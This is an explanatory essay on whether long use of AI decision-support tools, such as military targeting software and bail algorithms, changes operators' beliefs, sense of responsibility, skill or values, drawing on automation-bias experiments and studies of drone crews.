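# How AI tools may change the values and judgment of the people who operate them

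## What could an AI tool change in the person who uses it?

Many people now make serious decisions with a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends an action. A doctor, a bail judge or a military officer reads the recommendation, accepts or rejects it, and is responsible for the outcome. Researchers have mostly studied whether these systems improve decisions. A more scattered literature in psychology, economics, military ethics and computer science bears on whether people who use them for a long time come to judge harm differently, take more risks or show less restraint.

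US military officers who approve or reject air strikes do much of this work on Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes what an officer sees and does. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes in live drone and satellite video. The officer picks a box, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches its effects, all on the same platform. In a series of US Army exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. People may end up doing even less of this work. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that parts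 of the software can be automated so far that a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

Much then depends on the officer's approval. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that it may not be enough to guarantee human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed is one concern, but even an officer who has all the time she wants and examines every box carefully could approve strikes that she would have refused two years earlier.

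She is an operator, meaning someone who directs an AI system, or approves or acts on its output, and is responsible for the result. Other operators include a judge who sees a recommended bail decision, a physician whose software flags a patient, a manager whose lending team uses a model, and an employee of an AI company who directs the company's own systems.

### Five things that can change

Suppose the officer approved half of the recommended strikes in January and nine in ten by June. She may not have changed, since the software could have improved or the enemy could have moved into the open. If she did change, there are five possible changes, and more than one may have happened.

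An AI tool may change what its operator believes about a case. If software labels an object in footage "military vehicle", and its labels have usually been right, she will be surer than the footage alone would have made her. If the software is accurate enough to justify that confidence, she has learned something. She shows automation bias if she follows the label when her own evidence should have led her to reject it, or if she misses a threat because the software didn't mark it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. One of its examples doesn't involve AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty. The opposite mistake,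 algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice although it is at least as reliable as the alternative. Both are mistakes about facts, and a person can make either without any change in her values.

The tool could also change how much weight she gives to harm and gain. She may know just as well that the man in the box could be a farmer, but care less about it. Of the five changes, only this one is value drift in the strict sense, and only if it lasts. Wei Dai's argument that AI could corrupt human values concerns this kind of change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sorts the distortions an AI assistant might cause into beliefs, value judgments and actions, and it also reserves the word "values" for principles that hold across situations.

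The person using an AI tool may also feel less responsible for the outcome. A technical layer that has this effect is called a moral buffer. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that this is attractive because someone who deferred to a machine can spread the blame over the machine and the chain of command that authorised it.

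The evidence is mixed on whether working with an AI makes people feel less responsible. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the reverse in four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made an error, such as rejecting applicants from a protected group, with no indication of which member had caused it. They rated the human as more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they themselves were the human in the story. The bank was imaginary and no one's career was at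 stake, so this is weak evidence about how an officer feels after a bad strike, but it is reason not to assume that AI always reduces people's sense of responsibility.

Skill can fade without anybody noticing. An officer who has let software find the vehicles for a year may have become worse at finding them herself. Dobos and colleagues also discuss moral deskilling, an idea they credit to Shannon Vallor. On this view, people need practice to see what is ethically at stake, weigh it and act on their judgment, and they may lose the ability without that practice. Such an officer might fail to notice the house next door, even though she cares about the children in it as much as she ever did.

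Finally, an AI tool could change the personal consequences that operators face for their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. According to an account from the Minneapolis Fed, Albright distinguishes a prediction, which estimates a defendant's risk, from a recommendation, which also maps that risk to an action. The results fit the idea that a mistake has less serious consequences for a judge who can point to a recommendation if the defendant offends.

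Tennis offers an even cleaner case, although there the machine checks people's decisions afterwards and gives them no advice. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares line calls before and after 2006, when players gained the right to challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system review it. Overturning a wrong "out" call is awkward, because the call has already stopped the rally and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point. After review was introduced, officials called more close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls just inside it. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, but calls also shifted within matches, after a public reversal, towards avoiding the same mistake again. The paper found no evidence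 that overall accuracy got worse. Presumably the officials' moral values had not changed, but a wrong "out" call had become more troublesome than a wrong "in" call.

Moral disengagement and moral injury, two terms from psychology, do not fit neatly under any one of the five. Moral disengagement is the set of mental steps that let people do wrong without blaming themselves. Some of these steps make people feel less responsible ("the system picked it"), while others make the harm seem smaller by giving it a mild name. Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. If anything, it is evidence against value drift, since a person whose beliefs had changed to fit the act would be less distressed by it.

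### A model of one approval

Some simple arithmetic shows why these changes are hard to tell apart from outside. Let *p* be the chance, as the officer sees it, that the target is legitimate. Let *B* be the benefit of hitting a legitimate target, *H* the weight she gives to the harm of hitting the wrong one, *r* the share of responsibility she feels, and *c* what it costs her to act. She approves when

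*pB* > (1 − *p*)*rH* + *c*

The left side is the gain she expects, and the right side is the harm she expects, weighted by how responsible she feels for it, plus the burden of acting. Solving for *p* shows that she approves when *p* is greater than (*rH* + *c*) / (*B* + *rH*).

If *B* = 1 and *H* = 20, hitting the wrong people is twenty times as bad as hitting the right ones is good. When the officer feels fully responsible and acting has no downside for her, the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2%, so she refuses if she is only 93% sure. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

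| Officer | Numbers | Approves when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | *B* = 1, *H* = 20, *r* = 1, *c* = 0 | 95.2% |
| Feels half as responsible | *r* = 0.5 | 90.9% |
| Gives harm half the weight | *H* = 10 | 90.9% |
| Gives gain twice the weight | *B* = 2 | 90.9% |
| Pays a price for approving | *c* = 0.5 | 97.6% |
| Pays a price for refusing | *c* = −0.5 | 92.9% |

An officer who feels half as responsible behaves exactly like one who cares half as much, and both now approve at 93%. An employer couldn't tell them apart from their approvals, however long the record, because *r* and *H* enter the formula only as a product. But only the second officer's values have changed, so restoring the old threshold would require a different remedy for each.

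The negative cost in the last row is plausible if the officer must write a justification every time she overrides the software. Refusing a strike then takes more work than approving it, so she will approve some strikes that she would otherwise have turned down.

The software can also lead the officer to approve a strike without changing her threshold. Suppose the footage alone leaves her 90% sure that the target is legitimate. She expects a gain of 0.9 and a harm of 2.0, so she refuses, and she would refuse even if she felt only half responsible. A confident label from the software then makes her 97% sure. The expected gain is now 0.97 against a harm of 0.6, and she approves, though her threshold is still 95.2%. Whether she was right to approve depends on how accurate the label is. If such targets turn out to be legitimate only 90% of the time, ten strikes in a hundred hit the wrong people,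 where she expected three. Skill has no separate term in the formula, but it affects *p*, because a skilled officer's estimate stays close to the truth.

The model is crude. It covers only mistakes of identity and leaves out bystanders near a legitimate target. Under the model, she would also accept any harm for a large enough benefit, but many people have acts they will not do at all, which amounts to an infinite *H*. Someone who moves from "never" to "only if I am 99% sure" has changed a great deal, though hardly any of her decisions would look different.

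In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the military's Maven AI detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men died. A third, who lost an arm, said they had been driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. The detection must have changed what the commander believed was there. Shabibi's account does not settle whether it also made the decision feel less like the commander's own, or whether any commander in the middle of that raid would have fired on any vehicle, however it was spotted.

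Experimenters can ask people about each part of a decision separately. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulated drone mission classified ambiguous images as enemies or civilians and rated their confidence. They then heard an artificial agent's opinion, which they did not know was random. They could keep or reverse their answer, and they rated their confidence again before choosing whether to fire. This design can detect a change in what participants believe about the target, which the final choice alone might not reveal.

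### Two tests

To help distinguish value drift from other changes, one can ask whether a change persists after the tool is taken away and whether it carries over to tasks the person does without it.

If the officer approves at 93% only because the software shares the blame, or because overriding it means filling in a form, her old threshold should return when the software is removed. Decisions do sometimes reverse like this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied judges up for re-election in competitive partisan contests. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards their release decisions returned to normal. Here public scrutiny came and went while the algorithm stayed in place, but in either case a change that disappears with the pressure behind it was probably never a change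 in what the person cared about.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, have given the persistence test a formal version. Write 1 for a decision made with the algorithm's help and 0 for one made without it, and let *Y* be the outcome of the latest decision in the series. They define three effects, each an average over decision-makers:

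- immediate effect: *Y*(0, …, 0, 1) − *Y*(0, …, 0, 0)
- habituation effect: *Y*(1, …, 1, 1) − *Y*(0, …, 0, 1)
- skilling effect: *Y*(1, …, 1, 0) − *Y*(0, …, 0, 0)

The total effect of having the tool combines the immediate effect, which occurs on first use, and the habituation effect, which long use adds. A trial that reports only the total therefore cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. The skilling effect tests persistence by comparing people who had the tool and lost it with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi are concerned with the loss of skills and with patients' health, but a researcher could also use a moral judgment as the outcome *Y*. To estimate all of these effects, they propose giving some people the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times.

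Persistence doesn't prove value drift, because lost skill also persists, as does a belief the officer picked up from the software, such as that vehicles on a certain road are nearly always military. The carry-over test helps rule out these explanations. The officer is given a written case with no software in it and told that the chance of a legitimate target is 93% and that the decision is hers alone. Her beliefs, her skill at reading footage and the difficulty of acting then have little effect on her choice, and *r* is as close to 1 as instructions can bring it. If she approves where similar officers who never had the tool refuse, the most likely explanation is that the weights themselves have changed. Testing her on a case from policing or medicine would show whether the change extends to other fields.

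Neither test is conclusive. Written answers have no consequences for the people giving them, who may say what they think they should. A person can also grow callous about one kind of act and stay gentle in everything else, so a change that doesn't carry over may still be real but narrow.

### Why most studies last one session

Both tests need time, and the usual experiment is short. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Ten of the studies gave such feedback in at least one condition, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials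 of algorithmic assistance and found that 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated exposure. On moral decisions, *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most earlier work used short interactions and all-or-nothing sacrifice dilemmas. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) concludes that studies of this kind cannot determine whether an effect lasts.

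Much of the reason is practical. Participants drop out of long studies, and *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating human-AI systems, warns that the dropouts may follow a pattern. That could invalidate research on values. If the officers who feel uneasy about the work are the ones who leave, those who remain will look more callous on average even if none of them has changed. Records of ordinary use would help, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that AI providers hold most of the data privately and that sharing it exposes users. Its examples of controlled long-term research include a three-week experiment on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support.

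Another obstacle is that the tools change. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is reasonable for a short trial but hard to guarantee over a year of software updates. The persistence test also requires withdrawing a working system from people who have come to depend on it, and a wartime commander has little reason to agree to that. Meanwhile, the number of people exposed keeps growing. Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS put the number at roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months.

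## Do operators defer to AI advice against their own judgment?

An officer who approves whatever the software recommends will approve the same strikes whether she is merciful or callous, so her values can affect the outcome only if she uses her own judgment. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that human approval will become a rubber stamp, but Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they frequently have no evidence for this. Experiments so far have produced widely different results. In one, officers in training seemed to ignore the AI, and in another, people deferred to the AI about two-thirds of the time.

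### How automation bias arises

Accepting a recommendation may take only a click, while checking it means studying the footage, considering other explanations and perhaps waiting for another sensor. Dobos and colleagues link automation bias to people's habit of saving mental effort through shortcuts, for which the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor introduced the term "cognitive miser" in 1984. An officer who accepts a recommendation and sees nothing go wrong will probably check the next one a little less closely, and so find fewer of the errors that would have reminded her to check.

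Accurate tools can make over-reliance worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical case, an officer knows that her software is wrong 10% of the time, so she checks nine recommendations in ten and catches every error among them. On average, she approves one wrong recommendation in every hundred. An improved version is wrong only 2% of the time, so she checks just one in five. She now approves an average of 1.6 wrong recommendations per hundred, even though the software makes a fifth as many errors.

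Still, a person who follows a machine into a mistake isn't necessarily biased. Let *a* be the chance that the officer's own reading of a case is right, and *b* the chance that the software's is. If there are only two possible answers, the two disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the software is the one that's right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / (*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*))

The software's chance of being right is more than half whenever *b* is greater than *a*. With *a* at 80% and *b* at 98%, it is about 92%, so she should normally defer to the software. But if she can plainly see a tractor where the label reads "military vehicle", her judgment in that case may be 99.5% reliable, and the software's chance of being right drops to about 20%. If she defers to the software even then, she is showing automation bias.

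That would be an error of commission. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, one of several cases in Kahn and colleagues' 2024 paper on automation bias, involved an error of omission. The car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, did not see the trailer either.

The same paper compares two American air-defence systems with similar automatic functions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot system misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In a third incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. In some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted the training for rote drills that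 left little room for judgment. The Navy taught crews of its AEGIS system to rely more on themselves, but this did not prevent a disaster in 1988. AEGIS correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

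*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of the experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, and some features in the picture were partly or completely hidden.

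After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often, but among advisers still in testing, the AI persuaded them more often than the human did. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for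 the top of the scale is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the knowledge questions correctly.

Switching is a poor measure of automation bias because it counts people who accept a good correction along with people who abandon a right answer. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn measured how many of the switches that followed the AI's advice replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing when to follow its advice.

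In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer by matching the picture against a guide. Anyone who gave up a right answer in those rounds had followed the machine despite evidence on the screen.

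The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%, but the paper's regression predicts rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. Both pairs of figures describe much the same behaviour with different denominators. The lower pair appears to count every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The regression covers only rounds with wrong advice, which should be about half of that total.

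| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the person followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if that was half | about 18% | about 8% |
| Regression prediction, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher figures better measure how often bad advice misleads people. A wrong recommendation misled cadets about one time in twelve and civilians more than one time in six.

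The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials (44.4% for cadets, 45.1% for civilians), and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. But the 45% probably mixes aversion with agreement, which weakens that conclusion. If half of the rounds carried right advice, both groups "rejected" it around nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe unless the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who kept it. The totals support this reading, because they match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. The cadets may even have been less averse than the civilians, since they were better at the task and more of their unchanged answers were probably right from the start.

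Kahn and colleagues think military training and West Point's teaching about AI may have protected the cadets from bad advice, but they say they cannot prove it. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%, close to chance. The gap between the groups in resisting bad advice remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But background in AI had no detectable effect of its own, which is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI is what helps.

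Other differences between the groups remain. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI tools became far more common in between. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one American academy, where 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey for a little course credit. A trial that assigned some cadets to the training and others to wait for it would give better evidence of the training's effect than any statistical adjustment can.

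The cadets were also more sensitive to how the researchers described an adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Caring about test results would be sensible in a real unit, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were, if anything, easier to influence with a baseless claim about testing.

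### Approving strikes on a replica system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky studied a task closer to deciding to kill people than identifying an aircraft is. They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limits and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

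Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from AI, especially when the strike was likely to harm many civilians, and that more detailed information eliminated this gap. The study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim on the last point. It states that "explainable AI" features, which give the user some insight into a recommendation, reduced the aversion to AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

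It is tempting to read the larger gap in high-harm cases as a sign that people trust AI less when more is at stake. The model of approval from the previous section shows that they needn't. Take an officer who feels fully responsible and pays no price for acting, and add a harm *C* to bystanders, which occurs whether or not the target is legitimate. She approves when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *C*

and her threshold becomes (*H* + *C*) / (*B* + *H*). With *B* = 1 and *H* = 20, it is 95.2% when no bystanders are at risk and 97.6% when *C* = 0.5. Suppose she is 98% sure of a target when a human analyst vouches for it and 96% sure when the software does. She approves both strikes if no bystanders are near, but only the analyst's if some are. Her distrust of the software is the same two points in both cases. The higher threshold has merely made it count.

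Shereshevsky says that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, and an officer who approves nearly everything from both sources would show no difference. Participants' greater trust in the analysts doesn't prove algorithm aversion either, since they may have had good reason for it.

People approved fewer strikes on the software's advice, which is evidence against the idea that it acted as a strong moral buffer. Such a buffer would have made the harm weigh on them less, so they should have approved more. Perhaps they felt no less responsible, or perhaps they felt less responsible but their distrust of the software outweighed this.

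Fuller information made participants as willing to strike on the software's intelligence as on an analyst's, which improves decisions only if the software's intelligence is as reliable as the analyst's. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An explanation is most useful when it gives the officer something she can check herself.

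### Labels that made no difference

Dobos and colleagues had 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy operate a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, camera or phone walked towards or past friendly soldiers. Trainees could fire with a mouse click, but their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software.

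The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether accurate or not. Correct labels could have prevented many errors. In one of the two settings, trainees made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they must have fired at a fair number of people who posed no threat.

The experiment was small, however, and could have missed a moderate effect. The standard errors for the labels ran from 0.21 to 0.43. By comparison, the model's estimate for the switch from rifle to camera was about −1.7, with a standard error of around 0.2. The researchers had also told participants that the labels might be wrong, which they think may have led some to ignore the labels. They suggest that people may feel more comfortable trusting their own eyes, even when they believe the software is probably right.

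### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which used simulated drone missions. Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. They then showed one photograph again without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A robot that gave random opinions disagreed with the participant in half of the trials.

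When the robot disagreed, 135 students reversed their identification 58% of the time, and 423 adults in an online version did so 67% of the time. Both groups' decisions about whether to fire followed a similar pattern. The students' first identifications were right 72% of the time, but their final ones after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, worse than guessing.

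The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they had no way to find out how often it did. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Someone who believes a machine is better at choosing between two answers, and can't check which is right, should usually defer to it, so the participants' mistake was to believe the robot was better on so little evidence.

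Many students deferred to the robot without being persuaded. Those who reversed an identification were, on average, 49% confident in their original answer and 48% confident in the opposite one afterward. Those who kept their original answer had started out much more confident, at 66%. In both experiments, people were less willing to abandon a judgment that the target was civilian than a judgment that it was hostile, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The robot's advice still led some people to fire on targets they had first judged civilian.

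These experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. Studies that compared the two found little or no more deference to the machine. West Point cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, and the Israeli personnel favoured humans. The robot's appearance also made little difference. In the online version, participants changed 68% of their identifications when a humanlike robot that talked and gestured disagreed with them, and 65% when the disagreement came from a machine that showed its answer in a text box.

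### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from what people could check. The Australian trainees could see the stranger while they decided, and the labels hardly changed their decisions. West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they rarely gave up a right answer. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture, and they usually gave in. In the formula for disagreements, *a* is high for people who can check a case, and they know that it is high.

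The participants who deferred most were civilians, but this may not mean that military people are harder to sway, since the 62 participants in *Robots in the moral loop* were US military cadets.

The participants had to choose between the lives of soldiers and of civilians, and about half moved towards their adviser's recommendation, whether the adviser was a robot or a human. Military training may still help, but it doesn't seem to be enough for a moral trade-off, where operators have no guide to check the advice against.

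High stakes do not reliably make people resist AI advice. The Israeli personnel became warier of the software as the expected harm to civilians grew. But Holbrook and colleagues showed their participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and most still deferred when the robot's advice contradicted their judgment. People may have a reason to be careful when the stakes are high but still be unable to tell good advice from bad.

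The same goes for warnings about error. The Australian trainees heard that the labels could be wrong and seem to have disregarded the labels. Holbrook's participants heard much the same about the robot but followed it anyway. Knowing that a machine sometimes errs doesn't help an operator tell whether it has erred this time, so the effect of a warning may depend on whether she has other information to judge by.

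The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the final image. Neither study resembles a targeting cell with a queue of targets, and reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve each target are disputed.

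The experiments also varied in realism. The Israeli experiment copied a working system and the Australian one used filmed scenes with role players, while Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It is mildly encouraging that the two more realistic experiments found little deference. But no lives were at stake in any of them, and participants who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would on an ordinary shift.

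Whether people form their own judgment before seeing the machine's may matter more than any of this. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. An officer using Maven sees the yellow box first, so she may never form a view of her own that the software could contradict. Because the experiments measure how often people abandon a judgment, they may underestimate how often people fail to make one.

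### What one session cannot measure

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short to capture the effect that should worry an employer most, which is months of good recommendations wearing down the habit of checking. In the aircraft and drone tasks, participants did not learn during the real trials whether the advice had been right, so its record in those trials could not affect their trust. Horowitz and Kahn's curve, in which trust in AI rises and then falls with experience, compares different people at one moment. It can't establish how an operator's trust changes as she gains experience, because people who seek out experience with AI may have differed from the others all along.

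The experiments also barely measure values. They record whether people changed an answer or approved a strike, and Holbrook's confidence ratings give some information about belief. None of the five tested whether participants cared less about civilian deaths afterwards, either without the machine or in a different kind of decision. *Robots in the moral loop* did ask cadets about the value of lives after three months with an adviser, but not before, so it can't show whether their moral judgment changed over that time.

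## What did flying armed drones do to their crews?

The experiments described so far were short, and nobody died in them. American crews have flown armed drones since the early 2000s and British crews since 2007, and some crew members have spent years watching strangers on a screen and occasionally killing them. Studies of these crews show what can happen to people who kill through a screen as their regular job and go home after each shift, although the studies don't test AI advice.

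Most of the studies concern the Predator and the larger Reaper. According to Campo (2015), the pilot positions the aircraft and releases the weapon during a strike, while a sensor operator holds the camera on the target and may guide the weapon in with a laser. Both watch the video the whole time. British crews have a third member, who handles intelligence.

### The case for expecting callous crews

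For most of the history of air power, crews who attacked from further away saw less of the people they killed. In *The Distance Paradox*, the ethicist Peter Lee traces this from 1918, when the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and could see a burning city but no individual people. By 2003 the Royal Air Force had a cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. Dave Grossman, who writes on the psychology of killing, argued that people's resistance to killing weakens as distance grows. On that view, drone crews on another continent should have found killing very easy.

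The psychologist Albert Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, gave a more detailed reason to worry. His theory lists eight forms of moral disengagement, and he found most of them in drone warfare:

- People can make the act look better. They justify it by a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse (a drone strike kills fewer people than a bombing raid), or give it a harmless name. In American slang, the summary of intelligence on a suspect was a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "jackpot".
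- They can feel less responsible by passing the decision up the chain of command, or by splitting the work into small steps that each look innocent.
- They can play down the result. Officials often counted bystanders killed in a strike as enemies unless evidence after their deaths proved otherwise.
- They can think less of the victims, either by seeing them as less than human or by blaming them for what happened.

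Most of Bandura's examples come from official rules and slang, which are poor evidence of what a particular pilot thinks. He acknowledged that little was known about the pilots' attitudes because of secrecy. He also reported that close-up video of dead women and children haunted the pilots, which is evidence against the idea that the screen protected them.

Four former US drone operators denounced "an institutional culture callous to the death of children and other innocents" in a 2015 open letter quoted by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University site. The four had evidently not become callous themselves, or at least had not stayed that way.

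Lee replied in *Drone crews and moral engagement* (2017) that Bandura had generalised from a narrow picture of American strikes. British Reaper crews had worked for several years under a rule of zero civilian casualties, and they regularly refused shots that might have broken it. Sometimes this meant watching while friendly soldiers stayed under fire. Lee argued that these crews suffered because they were morally engaged.

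Bandura answered in *Moral disengagement revisited* that people can be morally engaged in a mission and disengaged from the killing it requires. He and Lee also disagreed about a British sensor operator's remark that Islamic State fighters were the easiest enemy he would ever face, because they executed gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura considered it a way of dehumanizing the enemy.

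No interview could settle that disagreement. It also shows a weakness in applying Bandura's theory to drone crews, because the theory can explain almost any reaction afterwards. Someone applying it can say that a calm pilot has disengaged and that a distressed one has failed to. To test it properly, researchers would need to find out whether, for instance, crews who talk in euphemisms take shots that other crews refuse. Neither man had such data.

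### What the crews said

Lee had unusually good access. He spent weeks with both British Reaper squadrons and watched strikes over the crews' shoulders. *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020) reports that by the time he finished his book, he had interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses and partners.

The crews had never been further from their targets, but at full zoom they saw about as much as McCudden had from 100 yards, and they watched for far longer. One pilot told Lee about following a man for weeks, learning when he ate and watching him play with his children. After the strike, the crew kept the drone overhead and saw the family receive the body. Lee calls this combination of physical distance and visual closeness the distance paradox.

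Only a few of the people he interviewed claimed that the work hadn't affected them, and the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim. Reactions varied widely. Two people had become unable to kill, even when the target was lawful and the strike authorised. One very experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold", with a heart rate that barely changed.

American crews gave a similar range of answers to Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown drones himself. He interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators who had killed someone. After their first kill, 94% had some emotional, social or cognitive reaction, but pride counted as a reaction, so the figure doesn't show how many were troubled by the killing. About 74% reported an emotional reaction to a first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. Among those who reported a cognitive reaction,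 93% said it was positive, and one person said that a strike earns "street cred".

Negative emotions were less common. Campo found them in 36% of crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialise after a strike and in 15% of those whose squadrons did. About three-quarters were in the first group, so the overall figure must be around 31%. Many crew members were both glad to have protected soldiers on the ground and sorry to have killed someone.

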